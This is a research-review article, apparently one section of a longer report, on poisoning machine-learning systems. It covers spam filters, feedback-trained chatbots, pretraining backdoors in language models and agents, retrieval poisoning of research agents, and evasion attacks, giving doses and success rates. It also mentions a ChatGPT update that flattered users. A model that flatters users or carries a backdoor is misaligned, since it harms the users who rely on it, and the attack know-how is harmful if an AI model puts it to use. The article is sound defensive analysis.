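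### How SpamBayes learns the wrong words

In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues measured the effect of poisoning on SpamBayes, a spam filter that they ran themselves. They used an archive of 92,189 emails based on mail from the energy company Enron. Their attacker could only send emails, which the victim correctly labelled as spam.

SpamBayes gives every word a score from 0 to 1:

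$$P(w) = \frac{s_w}{s_w + h_w}$$

Here $s_w$ is the share of spam messages in the training set that contain the word $w$, and $h_w$ is the share of honest messages that contain it. A word that appears only in honest mail scores 0, and one that appears only in spam scores 1. The filter moves the scores of rarely seen words towards a neutral value, because a few appearances are weak evidence.

SpamBayes scores a message by combining the scores of up to 150 of its words, choosing those with the most extreme scores. By default, it labels the message honest if the combined score is at most 0.15, spam if it is above 0.9, and "unsure" if it falls in between.

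In a dictionary attack, the attacker fills spam with as many ordinary words as possible. Suppose the training set has 5,000 honest messages and 5,000 spam messages, and the attacker adds 101 emails that each contain the three words below.

| Word | Honest messages with it | Spam with it before the attack | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "meeting" | 1,000 | 200 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
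| "agenda" | 50 | 2 | 0.04 | 0.67 |
| "plumbing" | 5 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.95 |

These scores leave out the adjustment for rare words. The score for "meeting" hardly changes, because a thousand honest messages outweigh 101 attack emails. "Plumbing" goes from harmless to highly suspicious, because only five honest messages contain it. A small number of attack emails can do so much damage because most honest emails include a few uncommon words, such as names and products.

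In the experiment, the attacker added 101 emails to a training set of 10,000, or 1%. Each added email contained 90,000 common words. The filter then misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. Nelson and colleagues thought most users would get no benefit from a filter with this error rate. Users who turn it off see all the spam, including the attacker's.

The 1% figure makes the attack sound subtler than it is, because it counts messages and each attack email is very long. Judging by the researchers' figures for an attack twice the size, the 101 emails contained about three times as many words as the 10,000 ordinary messages combined. A limit on message length would stop this version of the attack.

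### Hiding one chosen email

A focused attack needs much less text. Nelson and colleagues imagine a contractor who wants to stop a customer from receiving a competitor's bid. The contractor sends the customer obvious spam containing words the bid will probably use, such as the competitor's name and products. When the customer labels it as spam, the filter learns to associate those words with spam and sends the bid to the spam folder.

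The researchers tested this on 20 randomly chosen legitimate emails, using 300 attack emails and an inbox of 5,000 messages. A well-informed attacker kept the targeted email out of the inbox 90% of the time. An attacker who guessed 30% of the email's words changed the email's label 60% of the time. Partial knowledge was enough because the scores of the guessed words rose a lot, while the scores of the other words fell only slightly.

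This took a larger share of the training data than the dictionary attack. The 300 emails amount to 6% of the inbox (the paper gives 16%, apparently by mistake). With 100 emails and half the words, the attack worked 32% of the time. The attack also works only if the filter retrains after the attack emails arrive and before the real one does.

Focused attacks are harder to detect than dictionary attacks. Nelson and colleagues tried a defence that trains a small filter with and without each new email, then rejects the email if it makes the filter worse at sorting known messages. It caught every dictionary attack email and wrongly rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. But it couldn't distinguish focused attack emails from ordinary spam, because focused attack emails do damage only when the targeted email arrives.

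The antivirus company Kaspersky found a similar weakness when it attacked its own spam model, DeepQuarantine. This neural network holds back suspicious emails so that the company's other filters can recheck them later, when they may be able to recognize new spam. It looks at technical headers, which contain traces of the program that sent the email. Its training labels come automatically from the rest of the anti-spam system, so an attacker doesn't need any user to report an email.

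Securelist's *How and why do we attack our own Anti-Spam?* describes an experiment in which researchers added fake headers to the training data, imitating one company's mail and labelled "spam". An attacker could get the same result by sending obvious spam in that company's style. Once the fakes exceeded about 5% of the training data, the model became very likely to quarantine the company's real mail.

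If the model trains on 100 million emails, 5% is 5 million, and Kaspersky thought its monitoring would probably notice that many. A backdoor needed far fewer emails. When the researchers used a date in the headers as the trigger, poisoning 0.1% of the data, which would be 100,000 emails, was enough to make the model misclassify the company's mail on that date.

The usual accuracy tests did not reveal either attack. One likely reason is that the test data contained the same share of fakes, with the same labels, as the training data. This is realistic if both come from the same stream of mail, but it means that the model is marked correct when it repeats the attacker's false labels. The researchers could detect these attacks by comparing the old and new models' scores for honest mail, although this comparison missed a backdoor whose trigger date was a year away.

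Kaspersky's researchers already knew which features the model used and where its labels came from. An outside attacker would have to find this out. The damage might also be milder than the researchers suggest. They warn that an attacker could cut off a company's correspondence with Kaspersky's clients, but DeepQuarantine only delays an email, and the recipient gets it if the second check finds nothing wrong.

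### Altered samples in a malware collection

Security companies also learn from files that the public submits. MITRE's *ATLAS* lists a 2020 incident at VirusTotal, where people upload suspicious files for antivirus products to scan. The security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware, software that locks a victim's files and demands payment. Someone had taken an existing sample, used a code-rewriting tool to produce many variants, and uploaded them within a short time.

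The variants shared 74% to 98% of their code, and all had the same creation time. Several antivirus companies labelled them as the original ransomware, although most of the variants wouldn't run.

MITRE classifies this as poisoning of the data that malware classifiers learn from. That is plausible because a model that trains on many broken files might learn their quirks instead of the features of working ransomware. But the entry doesn't identify any model that trained on the files or measure whether detection changed. It also cites no references and lists the attacker as unknown. The labels were not clearly wrong, since the files came from that ransomware. The incident is reasonable evidence that someone contaminated a shared collection, but not that any classifier got worse.

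### Ratings and reports as weapons

In 2017, a group of 4chan users left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app in the Google and Apple app stores, hoping to push down its ranking. Bursztein treats this as a kind of data poisoning. Strictly speaking, this is poisoning only if a model trained on the ratings, and he doesn't say that one did.

An average rating involves no learning. If an app has 100,000 ratings with an average of 4.5 stars, 5,000 one-star ratings bring it down to about 4.3. If the store deletes those one-star ratings, the average returns to 4.5, and other apps' ratings don't change. Bursztein doesn't report how far CNN's ranking fell.

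False reports may persuade a platform to remove a video, which is a direct attack on the video's owner. If the platform also uses the reports as training examples, its classifier may start to block similar videos that nobody reported. Withdrawing the reports would bring back the original video, but the platform would have to retrain the classifier to stop it from blocking the others.

It can also be hard to tell who is responsible for an attack. Bursztein describes attackers who gave fake likes to other people's legitimate content, either to hide their own activity or to get those people punished. A platform that assumes whoever received the likes also bought them would penalise an innocent user.

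### Trolls among a chatbot's teachers

Six years after Tay, Meta put a chatbot called BlenderBot 3 on a public website and asked visitors to rate its answers with a thumbs up or down. Meta planned to retrain it in large batches instead of updating it as feedback came in, according to *BlenderBot 3* (2022). This left time to look for bad feedback before the model learned from it.

Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, simulated poisoning by users. They trained a classifier to recognise offensive messages from 200 labelled examples, about ten per user. Its error rate rose from 4% when all the users labelled honestly to 31% when half were trolls who reversed 80% of their labels, compared with 50% for random guessing.

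The researchers looked for false labels by training models on part of the data and checking where the models' predictions differed from the remaining labels. The table shows the error rate after different kinds of removal.

| What the researchers removed | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 31% |
| All labels from suspicious users | 23% |
| Each suspicious label | 19% |
| Suspicious users, then suspicious labels from the rest | 12% |
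| Exactly the false labels (an ideal case) | 8% |

Removing whole users worked poorly by itself because it also discarded the trolls' correct labels, which the classifier could have used. The combined method recovered most of the lost accuracy, but the training set was tiny and real trolls may behave less predictably.

No method helped against "gaslight trolls", who submitted only subtly offensive messages and always labelled them safe. The error rate rose from 21% with no defence to 28% with the combined method. The training data contained no correctly labelled messages of this kind, so the models had little basis for telling that the labels were false.

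Meta's real users did less harm than the simulated ones. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) found that about 30% of participants had tried to trick the chatbot or sent it toxic messages. Yet much of their feedback seemed sincere. In these hostile conversations, paid reviewers approved of 81% of the answers that people liked and 77% of those they left unrated. In ordinary conversations, the figures were 92% and 85%. People who misbehaved were therefore less reliable judges, but they still tended to like the better answers.

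This may be why removing suspicious users' feedback raised the accuracy of Meta's reward model, which predicts whether people will approve of an answer, only from 80.7% to 82.0%. Labels from paid reviewers gave 88.8% with about a quarter as many examples.

After training on the conversations and both kinds of feedback, the chatbot gave good answers 94% of the time, up from 85%. Meta had shown that a chatbot can improve by learning from the public, even when some users are trolls. But the researchers don't describe any organised attempt to corrupt the ratings, so the result is weak evidence of how a chatbot would fare against a campaign like those against Gmail.

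### Votes on a language model's answers

Developers can also use votes to train a large language model directly. Some common methods compare the model during training with an earlier copy of itself:

$$r(x,y) = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to question $x$. Training raises $r$ for answers that users liked and lowers it for answers they disliked. Users can't write the answers themselves, which would seem to limit what they can teach the model.

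*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes a way around this limit. A user can word a request so that the model gives a false answer some of the time, then vote for that answer whenever it appears. The researchers simulated such votes and used them to train Zephyr-7B, a small open model. In the main tests, 10% of the 2,000 training examples were poisoned.

One false claim was that an invented animal, the "wag", exists. The attack raised the rate at which the model chose this claim in multiple-choice questions from 5% to as much as 65%. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 81%. The model's scores on a general-knowledge test stayed about the same, so a developer who checked only those scores would not have noticed the attack.

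The number of poisoned votes mattered more than their share of the data. When the researchers mixed 100 poisoned votes with 10,000 ordinary examples, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. They suggest that the ordinary feedback doesn't cancel the poison because that feedback concerns other subjects. Similarly, in the invented SpamBayes example, 5,000 honest messages gave the word "plumbing" little protection because only five of them contained it. A large training set may therefore not protect a model if few of its honest examples deal with the attacker's subject.

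The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. With up to 2,000 poisoned votes, the model went back to its original answers about wags and financial news. In a preliminary test with 5,000 poisoned votes out of 10,000, it gave false answers 16% of the time. The exception was computer code, where the model left out a security check in 60% of its programs after only 200 poisoned votes. Hillel and colleagues think it is easier to make a model prefer something it can already do than to teach it a new fact.

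The training method also seems to matter. With direct preference optimisation, a widely used alternative, the researchers report poisoned answers to about 11% of multiple-choice questions and 5% of open ones. They call this comparable to their main results, but it looks far weaker. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) makes the related point that false preferences affect a model less directly and less predictably than false numerical rewards do.

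*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) raises the possibility that poisoned feedback could also make a reward model favour particular demographic groups or political bodies. Researchers are still working on training methods that tolerate reversed votes, as in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026).

Hillel and colleagues didn't attack a commercial system, and a provider could limit how many votes it accepts from each user. But OpenAI does use thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback to train ChatGPT, according to its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On 25 April 2025, the company released an update that made ChatGPT flatter users and encourage their anger and doubts. It began to withdraw the update three days later, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

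The update had added a new reward based on these votes. In a statement quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI said that its changes had weakened the main reward signal. Nobody had attacked the system, and the votes came from ChatGPT's users in general. The episode confirms that votes can change a commercial model for everyone, but it doesn't show that one user could plant a chosen falsehood.

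## Can outsiders poison the web data that language models learn from?

Outsiders can get text into the data that language models learn from, and in experiments a few hundred poisoned documents were enough to give a model a hidden behaviour. But researchers have mostly studied the steps separately, measuring how planted text gets into a training set, how much of it is needed to affect a model, and whether the effect lasts. They used models much smaller than today's leading ones. A widely reported incident of 2026, in which an AI search summary stated that Donald Trump had died, probably involved no change to a model.

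A language model does most of its learning in a long first stage called pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text. Much of this text comes from the public web. A planted sentence has to get through several steps before it can affect the finished model:

1. A crawler, a program that copies web pages, has to visit the page while the sentence is there. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive of such copies.
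2. Software extracts the main text of the page and throws away menus and other clutter. The sentence has to be in the part it keeps.
3. Filters discard pages that are too short, too repetitive, badly written or in the wrong language. The page has to pass.
4. The model has to see enough of the poisoned text to learn from it.
5. The effect has to last through post-training, in which the developer uses selected examples and feedback to turn the raw model into an assistant.

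Someone who posts on the web controls none of these steps. A spammer who marks messages as "not spam" can reach the training data much more directly, because the votes go straight to the company that trains the filter.

### Cheap access to a dataset

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to show that an outsider could cheaply alter datasets gathered from the web. Some large image collections are only lists of web addresses and captions, and each developer downloads the pictures separately. If a website's owner lets its domain name expire, someone else can buy the name and supply different pictures to everyone who downloads the collection later. The researchers calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of either of two popular collections, or about 40,000 images in the smaller one, LAION-400M.

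Wikipedia was exposed in another way, because developers usually train on periodic snapshots of the site, and a snapshot can preserve a false edit that volunteers remove soon afterwards. The researchers estimated that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. They showed that outsiders could tamper with these datasets, but they didn't poison any of them, so their work did not show how poisoning would affect a language model.

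### 250 documents at every size

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and other institutions measured how much poisoned data an attack on a model needs. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Larger models got more training text, usually at a standard ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data.

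The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish when a chosen trigger appeared in the input and write normally otherwise. The researchers tested it using perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the point at which the text was noticeably worse. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250, the increase was above 200 for every model size by the end of training.

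If an attacker plants $n$ documents of $L$ tokens each, and a model with $P$ parameters trains on 20 tokens per parameter, the poisoned share of the data is

$$\frac{nL}{20P}$$

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them totaled 420,000 tokens. The table compares this with the number an attacker would need to control 0.1% of the data, a share assumed in earlier work.

| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Share made up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a 0.1% share |
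|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

If 250 documents are enough to poison a model of any size, training on more text doesn't protect large models the way it would if attackers needed a fixed percentage of the data. More text may even increase the risk, because a developer who collects more of the web gives attackers more places to leave those documents.

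A likely explanation is that the clean documents don't contain the trigger, so training on them doesn't make the model unlearn it, however many there are. Similarly, ordinary feedback on other subjects did little to cancel the poisoned votes in *LLM Hypnosis*. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models learn more from each example, which could make up for the dilution.

This explanation works best for a trigger that nobody else uses. If the poisoned documents instead make a false claim about a well-known subject, the training set also contains accurate documents on that subject, and a larger training set contains more of them. So the result probably doesn't mean that 250 web pages could make a large model place Paris in Spain.

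Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in two other settings. In one, a trigger made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen rather than their share. In the other, they fine-tuned a finished assistant (trained it further on a small set of examples) so that a trigger made it obey harmful requests. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean ones rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

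The experiments leave several gaps. The largest model was about 22 times the size of the smallest, but the leading commercial models are far larger still. The researchers put the poison directly into the training set, so it didn't have to survive a crawl or a filter. They also didn't put the pretrained models through realistic post-training. More training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor, which suggests some of the effect might fade. Printing gibberish is easy to learn, so a more complicated behaviour might take more examples.

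### From a web comment to a training set

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) examined the steps that Souly and colleagues had skipped. They asked whether an attacker could poison training data through the comments under articles and blog posts. Comments appear on a wide variety of sites, whereas Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a large open training set.

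The researchers posted nothing on live websites. They took 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl release, replaced existing comments with their own text, and ran the result through the software used to prepare Dolma 3. They found comments on 3.4% of the pages. The planted text survived extraction 71.9% of the time, and 5.5% of the remaining pages passed the filters. The chance of getting through all three stages is

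$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

or 0.13%. At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the training set would have to try about 192,000 pages (250 ÷ 0.0013). Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million, which they consider feasible with automated commenting.

Most pages failed the filters for reasons that had little to do with the poison. Basic rules on things like length and repetition let through 28.8% of the pages, a language filter kept 40.4% of those, and a quality filter kept 47.1% of what was left. Overall, 5.5% of the poisoned pages passed, only slightly less than the 7.2% of pages that passed with their original comments. The filters score a page as a whole, so one short comment makes little difference.

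The figure of 192,000 pages overstates the work involved in one respect, because it includes pages where nobody could leave a comment. About 97% of the sampled pages had no comments. Only about 6,500 of the 192,000 pages would have them, and those would supply all 250 documents.

In other respects it understates how hard an attack would be. A site may have a spam filter that doesn't show in the page's code, or a moderator may delete the comment before a crawler arrives. The sample also contained only pages that Common Crawl had already visited, while a real attacker would have to guess which pages the crawler would visit next. Commercial developers may also use different crawlers and stricter filters.

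Combining the 0.13% with Souly's 250 documents is also a problem, because those documents averaged 1,680 tokens and the planted comments averaged only 37.5 words. Nobody has shown that 250 short comments, each surrounded by someone else's article, would have the same effect as 250 long documents. Gibberish is also often lost in one of the newer steps in data preparation, in which a language model rewrites web text before training. In tests by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed gibberish poison but preserved about two-thirds of false claims written in ordinary prose.

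Graf and colleagues also considered automated web advertisements, which let a stranger pay to put text on other people's pages. This route doesn't work because a browser loads these advertisements separately, so their content was missing from the plain text that the crawl produced.

### Does the poison affect the finished model?

Graf and colleagues tested the effect of planted comments by training models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data that contained short texts favouring one brand over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. They then measured how often each model gave a higher probability to statements that favoured the promoted brand. An unbiased model would do this about half the time. The table shows how many percentage points the poison added to this rate, compared with a clean model of the same size.

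| Model size (parameters) | Poisoned share of tokens | Shift after pretraining | Shift after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.001% | +3.0 | +1.8 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | +11.2 | +2.3 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.1% | +19.0 | +2.6 |

The raw models clearly picked up the bias, the larger one even when the poison was very rare. Fine-tuning on clean examples then removed most of it, especially in the larger model. Labels such as "User" and "Assistant" would make the poison easy to spot, and when the researchers left them out, the effect on the largest model disappeared after fine-tuning. A shift of only two or three points may also be partly due to chance.

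Even the lowest dose was much larger than 250 comments. The 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on about 52 billion tokens, and 0.001% of that is 520,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 comments if each is about 50 tokens long. Graf and colleagues have shown that comments can reach a training set and that this kind of text can bias a raw model, but not that a realistic number of comments would noticeably change a finished assistant.

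### Backdoors that survived clean training

A backdoor appears to be harder to remove from an AI agent, which carries out tasks for its user, for example by running commands on their computer. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether poisoning the pretraining data alone could make an agent run an attacker's program when it encountered a trigger.

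The researchers trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent in three stages: training on good examples, training on preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning on computer tasks that software could check. One trigger for the backdoors was a rare string of characters, and the other was a kind of everyday text that a user's request might contain. The table shows how often each backdoor worked at least once in 32 tries.

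| Model size (parameters) | Rare trigger | Everyday trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 13.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 51.9% |
| 4 billion | 10.5% | 92.7% |

The clean training did almost nothing to remove the strongest backdoor. In the largest model, the everyday trigger worked 92.0% of the time after the first stage and 92.7% after the last. Agents trained without poison never ran the attacker's command. Without the trigger, poisoned agents produced the command in at most 0.06% of samples. The raw poisoned 4-billion-parameter models also scored about the same on general tests as a clean one (58.5% against 58.3%), so a developer who ran only the usual tests would have seen no sign of a problem.

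The 92.7% figure is the share of test requests for which at least one of 32 tries succeeded. An average success rate as low as 8% per try could produce this result. Hu and colleagues argue that the measure is fair because an agent in use will meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable for an attacker who doesn't care which user is affected, but the measure overstates the danger to any one user on any one occasion.

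The attack also took far more than 250 documents, since a share of 0.1% came to about 500,000. When the researchers cut the poison to 2,500 documents, the rare trigger worked for only 1.4% of requests in the 4-billion-parameter model, compared with 20.0% for the full dose in a matching run. They trained only one model at each lower dose and didn't test the everyday trigger with so little poison, so that trigger could be more effective. Writing the poisoned documents in a different style cut the everyday trigger's success rate from 92.7% of requests to 3.2%.

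A few hundred documents are enough to make a raw model produce gibberish, but making a finished agent carry out a specific harmful action appears to take much more, at least with published methods.

The effect of model size is harder to interpret, because larger models lost more of the poison during clean training in the brand experiment but kept more of it in the agent experiment. The trigger in the agent experiment may explain the difference. Fine-tuning on general question answering could erase a slight preference for one brand, but clean examples that never include the trigger don't correct how the model responds to it. This is only a guess, because the two experiments also differed in the models, the data and the measure of success. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable, which is possible, but they are extrapolating from models with 4 billion parameters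 or fewer.

### Activists who want to spoil the data

Some people publish false text in the hope of giving future AI systems so much bad information that they become less useful, according to TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*. One centre of this activity is the Reddit forum r/poisonai. It started in January 2026 and had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). Its members write absurd news stories for crawlers to collect. Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action against the forum because it was "clearly satire".

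A second project, Poison Fountain, also appeared in January 2026. Futurism reported that it tries to get technology companies' crawlers to collect poisoned training data. Red Hot Cyber, citing The Register, wrote that five people were behind it, some of them employees of major American AI companies. The poisoned data was likely to include code with hard-to-spot errors.

According to Red Hot Cyber, the project's supporters took encouragement from the October 2025 research by Souly and colleagues. In that research, the 250 documents made the model produce gibberish only after the trigger, and it wrote normally the rest of the time. A protester who wants ChatGPT to give everyone bad answers would have to make the model worse in general, which nobody in these experiments did with so few documents.

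General damage is probably much harder to cause. A model that learns from a page of faulty code also learns from all the working code on the web, and the developer can discard the faulty page or notice that the model's programs have stopped working. In the agent experiment, half a million poisoned documents left the models' general scores intact. This is some indirect evidence, but not a proper test of sabotage, because the researchers wanted the models to keep working.

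Activists may have a better chance with an obscure subject, because few other pages cover it. Graf and colleagues make the related point that the same number of planted pages would make up a larger share of the text in languages with less text online.

To show that a campaign had worked, someone would have to compare a model trained on the planted pages with an otherwise identical one trained without them. Usually only the developer could do this. A chatbot's wrong answer doesn't prove that the campaign caused it, since chatbots also make mistakes when nobody has planted false pages. AdNews quotes Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, who calls such attacks "pretty effective", but the article's only example of success is the false report of Trump's death.

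### The false report of Trump's death

In June 2026, Search Assist, a feature of the search engine DuckDuckGo, showed users a false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies on 7 June. The story came from a running joke on r/poisonai that Vice President JD Vance had given Trump the disease. *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died* (Dellinger, 2026) attributes the error partly to a coordinated attack and partly to the AI making false connections between sources.

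The evidence strongly suggests that DuckDuckGo's AI got the information through retrieval, which leaves the language model unchanged. AdNews, however, wrote that the model had "absorbed" the information, and the OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, also blamed poisoned training data.

DuckDuckGo's Search Assist is designed to scan the web for relevant content, write a short answer from what it finds, and link to one or two sources, according to the company's help pages. The AI Incident Database's *DuckDuckGo* page records that the false answer cited a made-up news article and an unrelated ABC News report. DuckDuckGo corrected the result and said the feature had been "deliberately tricked".

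The timing also makes training an unlikely explanation. The story gave 7 June as the date of death, and the press was reporting the false summary by 25 June. A company would have had to collect the posts, train a model on them and deploy it in under three weeks. Dellinger notes that DuckDuckGo relies on models from other companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral. It therefore couldn't have corrected the answer so quickly by retraining them itself.

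The activists got an AI product to give readers false information in its summary, but they didn't achieve the movement's goal of corrupting a model. The same model would have been unaffected in another product unless that product also retrieved the page.

### How little text a research agent needs

In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) measured this kind of attack under controlled conditions. A deep-research agent takes a question, runs many web searches, and writes a report with citations. The researchers asked three open systems 176 questions on 11 topics, such as restaurants, antivirus software and cancelling a subscription. The systems wrote their own search queries but kept finding the same pages. Sites where anyone can post, mainly Reddit, supplied 17% to 23% of the web addresses they retrieved.

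The researchers then intercepted the search results and added to one page's entry about 13 words promoting an invented product or business. They didn't change anything on the live web. The table shows how often the invented name appeared in the reports.

| System | Found the altered page | Named it, all reports | Named it, when page found | Named it, when page not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% | 0% |
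| STORM | 76.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% | 0% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% | 0% |

The results in the last column match what retrieval would produce. The names were invented, so the model had no knowledge of them, and they appeared only when the system had found the altered text. The model was GPT-4o-mini throughout, and nobody retrained it.

Adding more genuine text didn't solve the problem. When the systems retrieved whole Reddit discussions instead of short search results, the planted passage made up at most 4% of the retrieved text. The systems still named the invented product in 30% to 53% of the reports for which they had retrieved that passage.

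The main experiment favoured the attacker because the researchers first checked which pages each system retrieved for these questions, then altered the page that came up most often. In a further test with a more varied set of 460 questions about health supplements, Co-STORM retrieved the planted text 21.5% of the time, and 10% of its reports recommended an invented supplement.

The researchers counted the sources that commercial research agents cited. They didn't attack these agents, because that would have meant putting false text on the real web. Pages that the public can edit made up 12.1% of the citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% of those from OpenAI's Deep Research. This suggests the risk varies a lot between products, although an agent can also use a page without citing it.

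Poisoning a search result takes much less effort than poisoning a model. One page can be enough, and it can take effect as soon as a search engine indexes it. But the effect usually ends when someone removes the page or the search engine stops showing it. A poisoned model keeps its behaviour even if every planted page disappears, so its developer may have to retrain it. The same distinction applies to Tay, because trolls may have corrupted its stored replies without changing its model.

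### How to tell poisoned training from poisoned retrieval

The easiest way to check where a false claim came from is to ask the same question with web search switched off. If the claim disappears, it probably came from a retrieved page. If the model still makes the claim repeatedly in response to a neutral question, it may have learned it in training. The question needs to be neutral because a model may accept the premise of "How did the president die?" even if it has never come across the story.

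Other checks can help:

| Check | Suggests retrieval | Suggests training |
|---|---|---|
| Ask with search off | the claim disappears | the claim remains |
| Compare dates | the false page is newer than the model's training data | the page was online before the data were collected |
| Remove the page from the search results | the answer changes | the answer stays the same |
| Use the same model in another product without search | the claim is absent | the claim is present |

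Each check has weaknesses. A product may keep stored copies of web pages or old answers, so turning off the search may not remove everything it has retrieved. A claim that remains with search off isn't proof of an attack, since the model could have learned it from honest mistakes or invented it. Citations are only a clue, because a system might link to a page that agrees with something the model had already learned.

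None of these checks would reliably find a backdoor. The agents trained by Hu and colleagues behaved normally unless the trigger appeared, so an investigator who didn't know the trigger could ask thousands of questions without seeing anything wrong.

Even specialists often use "training data" for both problems. In February 2026, readers of the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog discussed a writer who had got ChatGPT and Google's AI tools to tell people that he was very good at eating hot dogs. The post's title, *Poisoning AI Training Data*, refers to training (Schneier, 2026), but retrieval could have produced the same answers. Asking again with search off would have been a simple way to check whether it had.

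A chatbot might retrieve a false page this month, and a developer might collect the same page to train a new model next year. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* describes a website that posed as an American think tank and published about a hundred reports in nine days, apparently to influence chatbots. An advertising firm created the site, and the Israeli government paid the firm through subcontracts. The column warns that such material becomes part of a model's training data, where readers can no longer see the source.

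That could happen, but only if the reports passed the same crawl and filters as any other page and the model learned their claims despite everything else written on the subject. A developer could check whether the reports got through by searching its training set for them. Outsiders can do this only for the few models with published training data, such as those trained on Dolma 3.

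## Do real attackers use the methods researchers study?

Much of the research on evasion uses gradients, which show how each small change to an input would affect a model's output, but there is almost no record of a real attacker using them. Phishers, who build fake login pages to steal passwords, mostly seem to use simple tricks such as blurring a logo. However, a well-made attack would probably go unrecorded, and in 2025 researchers showed that calculated changes could get a malicious file through Gmail.

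### What does a gradient give an attacker?

Suppose a detector looks at a screenshot of a web page and gives it a phishing score between 0 and 1. The gradient is a list with one number per pixel, showing how much the score would rise or fall if that pixel became slightly brighter. If an attacker changes each pixel $x_i$ by a small amount $\delta_i$, the score $s$ changes by about

$$\sum_i \frac{\partial s}{\partial x_i}\,\delta_i$$

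With this list, the attacker can make every change push the score down, which is why calculated noise can fool a model when random noise of the same strength can't. If each of 10,000 pixels can lower the score by 0.00005, changing them all in the right direction lowers it by 0.5, although no single change is visible. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and would typically move the score by only about 0.005.

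For a spam filter that adds up word weights, the gradient is the list of weights. In a neural network, the effect of one pixel depends on the others, so software has to calculate the gradient by working backwards through the model's layers, which requires the model's parameters.

An attacker who doesn't have the model can calculate the changes on a close substitute, as the Maryland researchers did for Content ID, or estimate the gradient by querying the real system. The crudest way to estimate it is to change one pixel at a time, which takes about 10,000 queries for a 10,000-pixel image and must be repeated after each step. Researchers have found methods that need fewer queries, but these still take many and work best when the system returns a score.

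Real systems rarely give outsiders that much feedback. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) describe how Facebook screens posts for spam. It checks first for automated activity, then for fake or hijacked accounts, then for unusual behaviour, and finally uses classifiers to judge the content. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which check was responsible, and the same post may get a different response the next time. The checks for automated activity also stop people who send many test posts in a short time.

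### Evidence that attackers guess

To find out what attackers do in practice, Apruzzese and colleagues first searched the AI Incident Database, which held more than 1,600 reports in August 2022. Searching for "evasion" returned two results, and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. When they presented the work in 2023, they said they had found no real incident that relied on gradients.

This is weak evidence, because a journalist writing about disguised copies of a video would probably not use either search term. Companies may also prefer not to publicise attacks on their products, and attacks that go unnoticed are not reported.

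The logs of a working phishing detector are more informative, because they include attacks that never made the news. A security company let researchers study a commercial detector that combines several image classifiers, such as one for logos and one for login forms. The detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages in July 2022. For the 40 websites that phishers imitated most, it gave uncertain results on 9,174 pages, which a human analyst then had to judge.

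Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of these pages, all of which had confused the detector, and stopped when they had found 100 that someone might have altered to evade it. The other 4,500 or so were unlike the training data, for example because a company had introduced a new logo.

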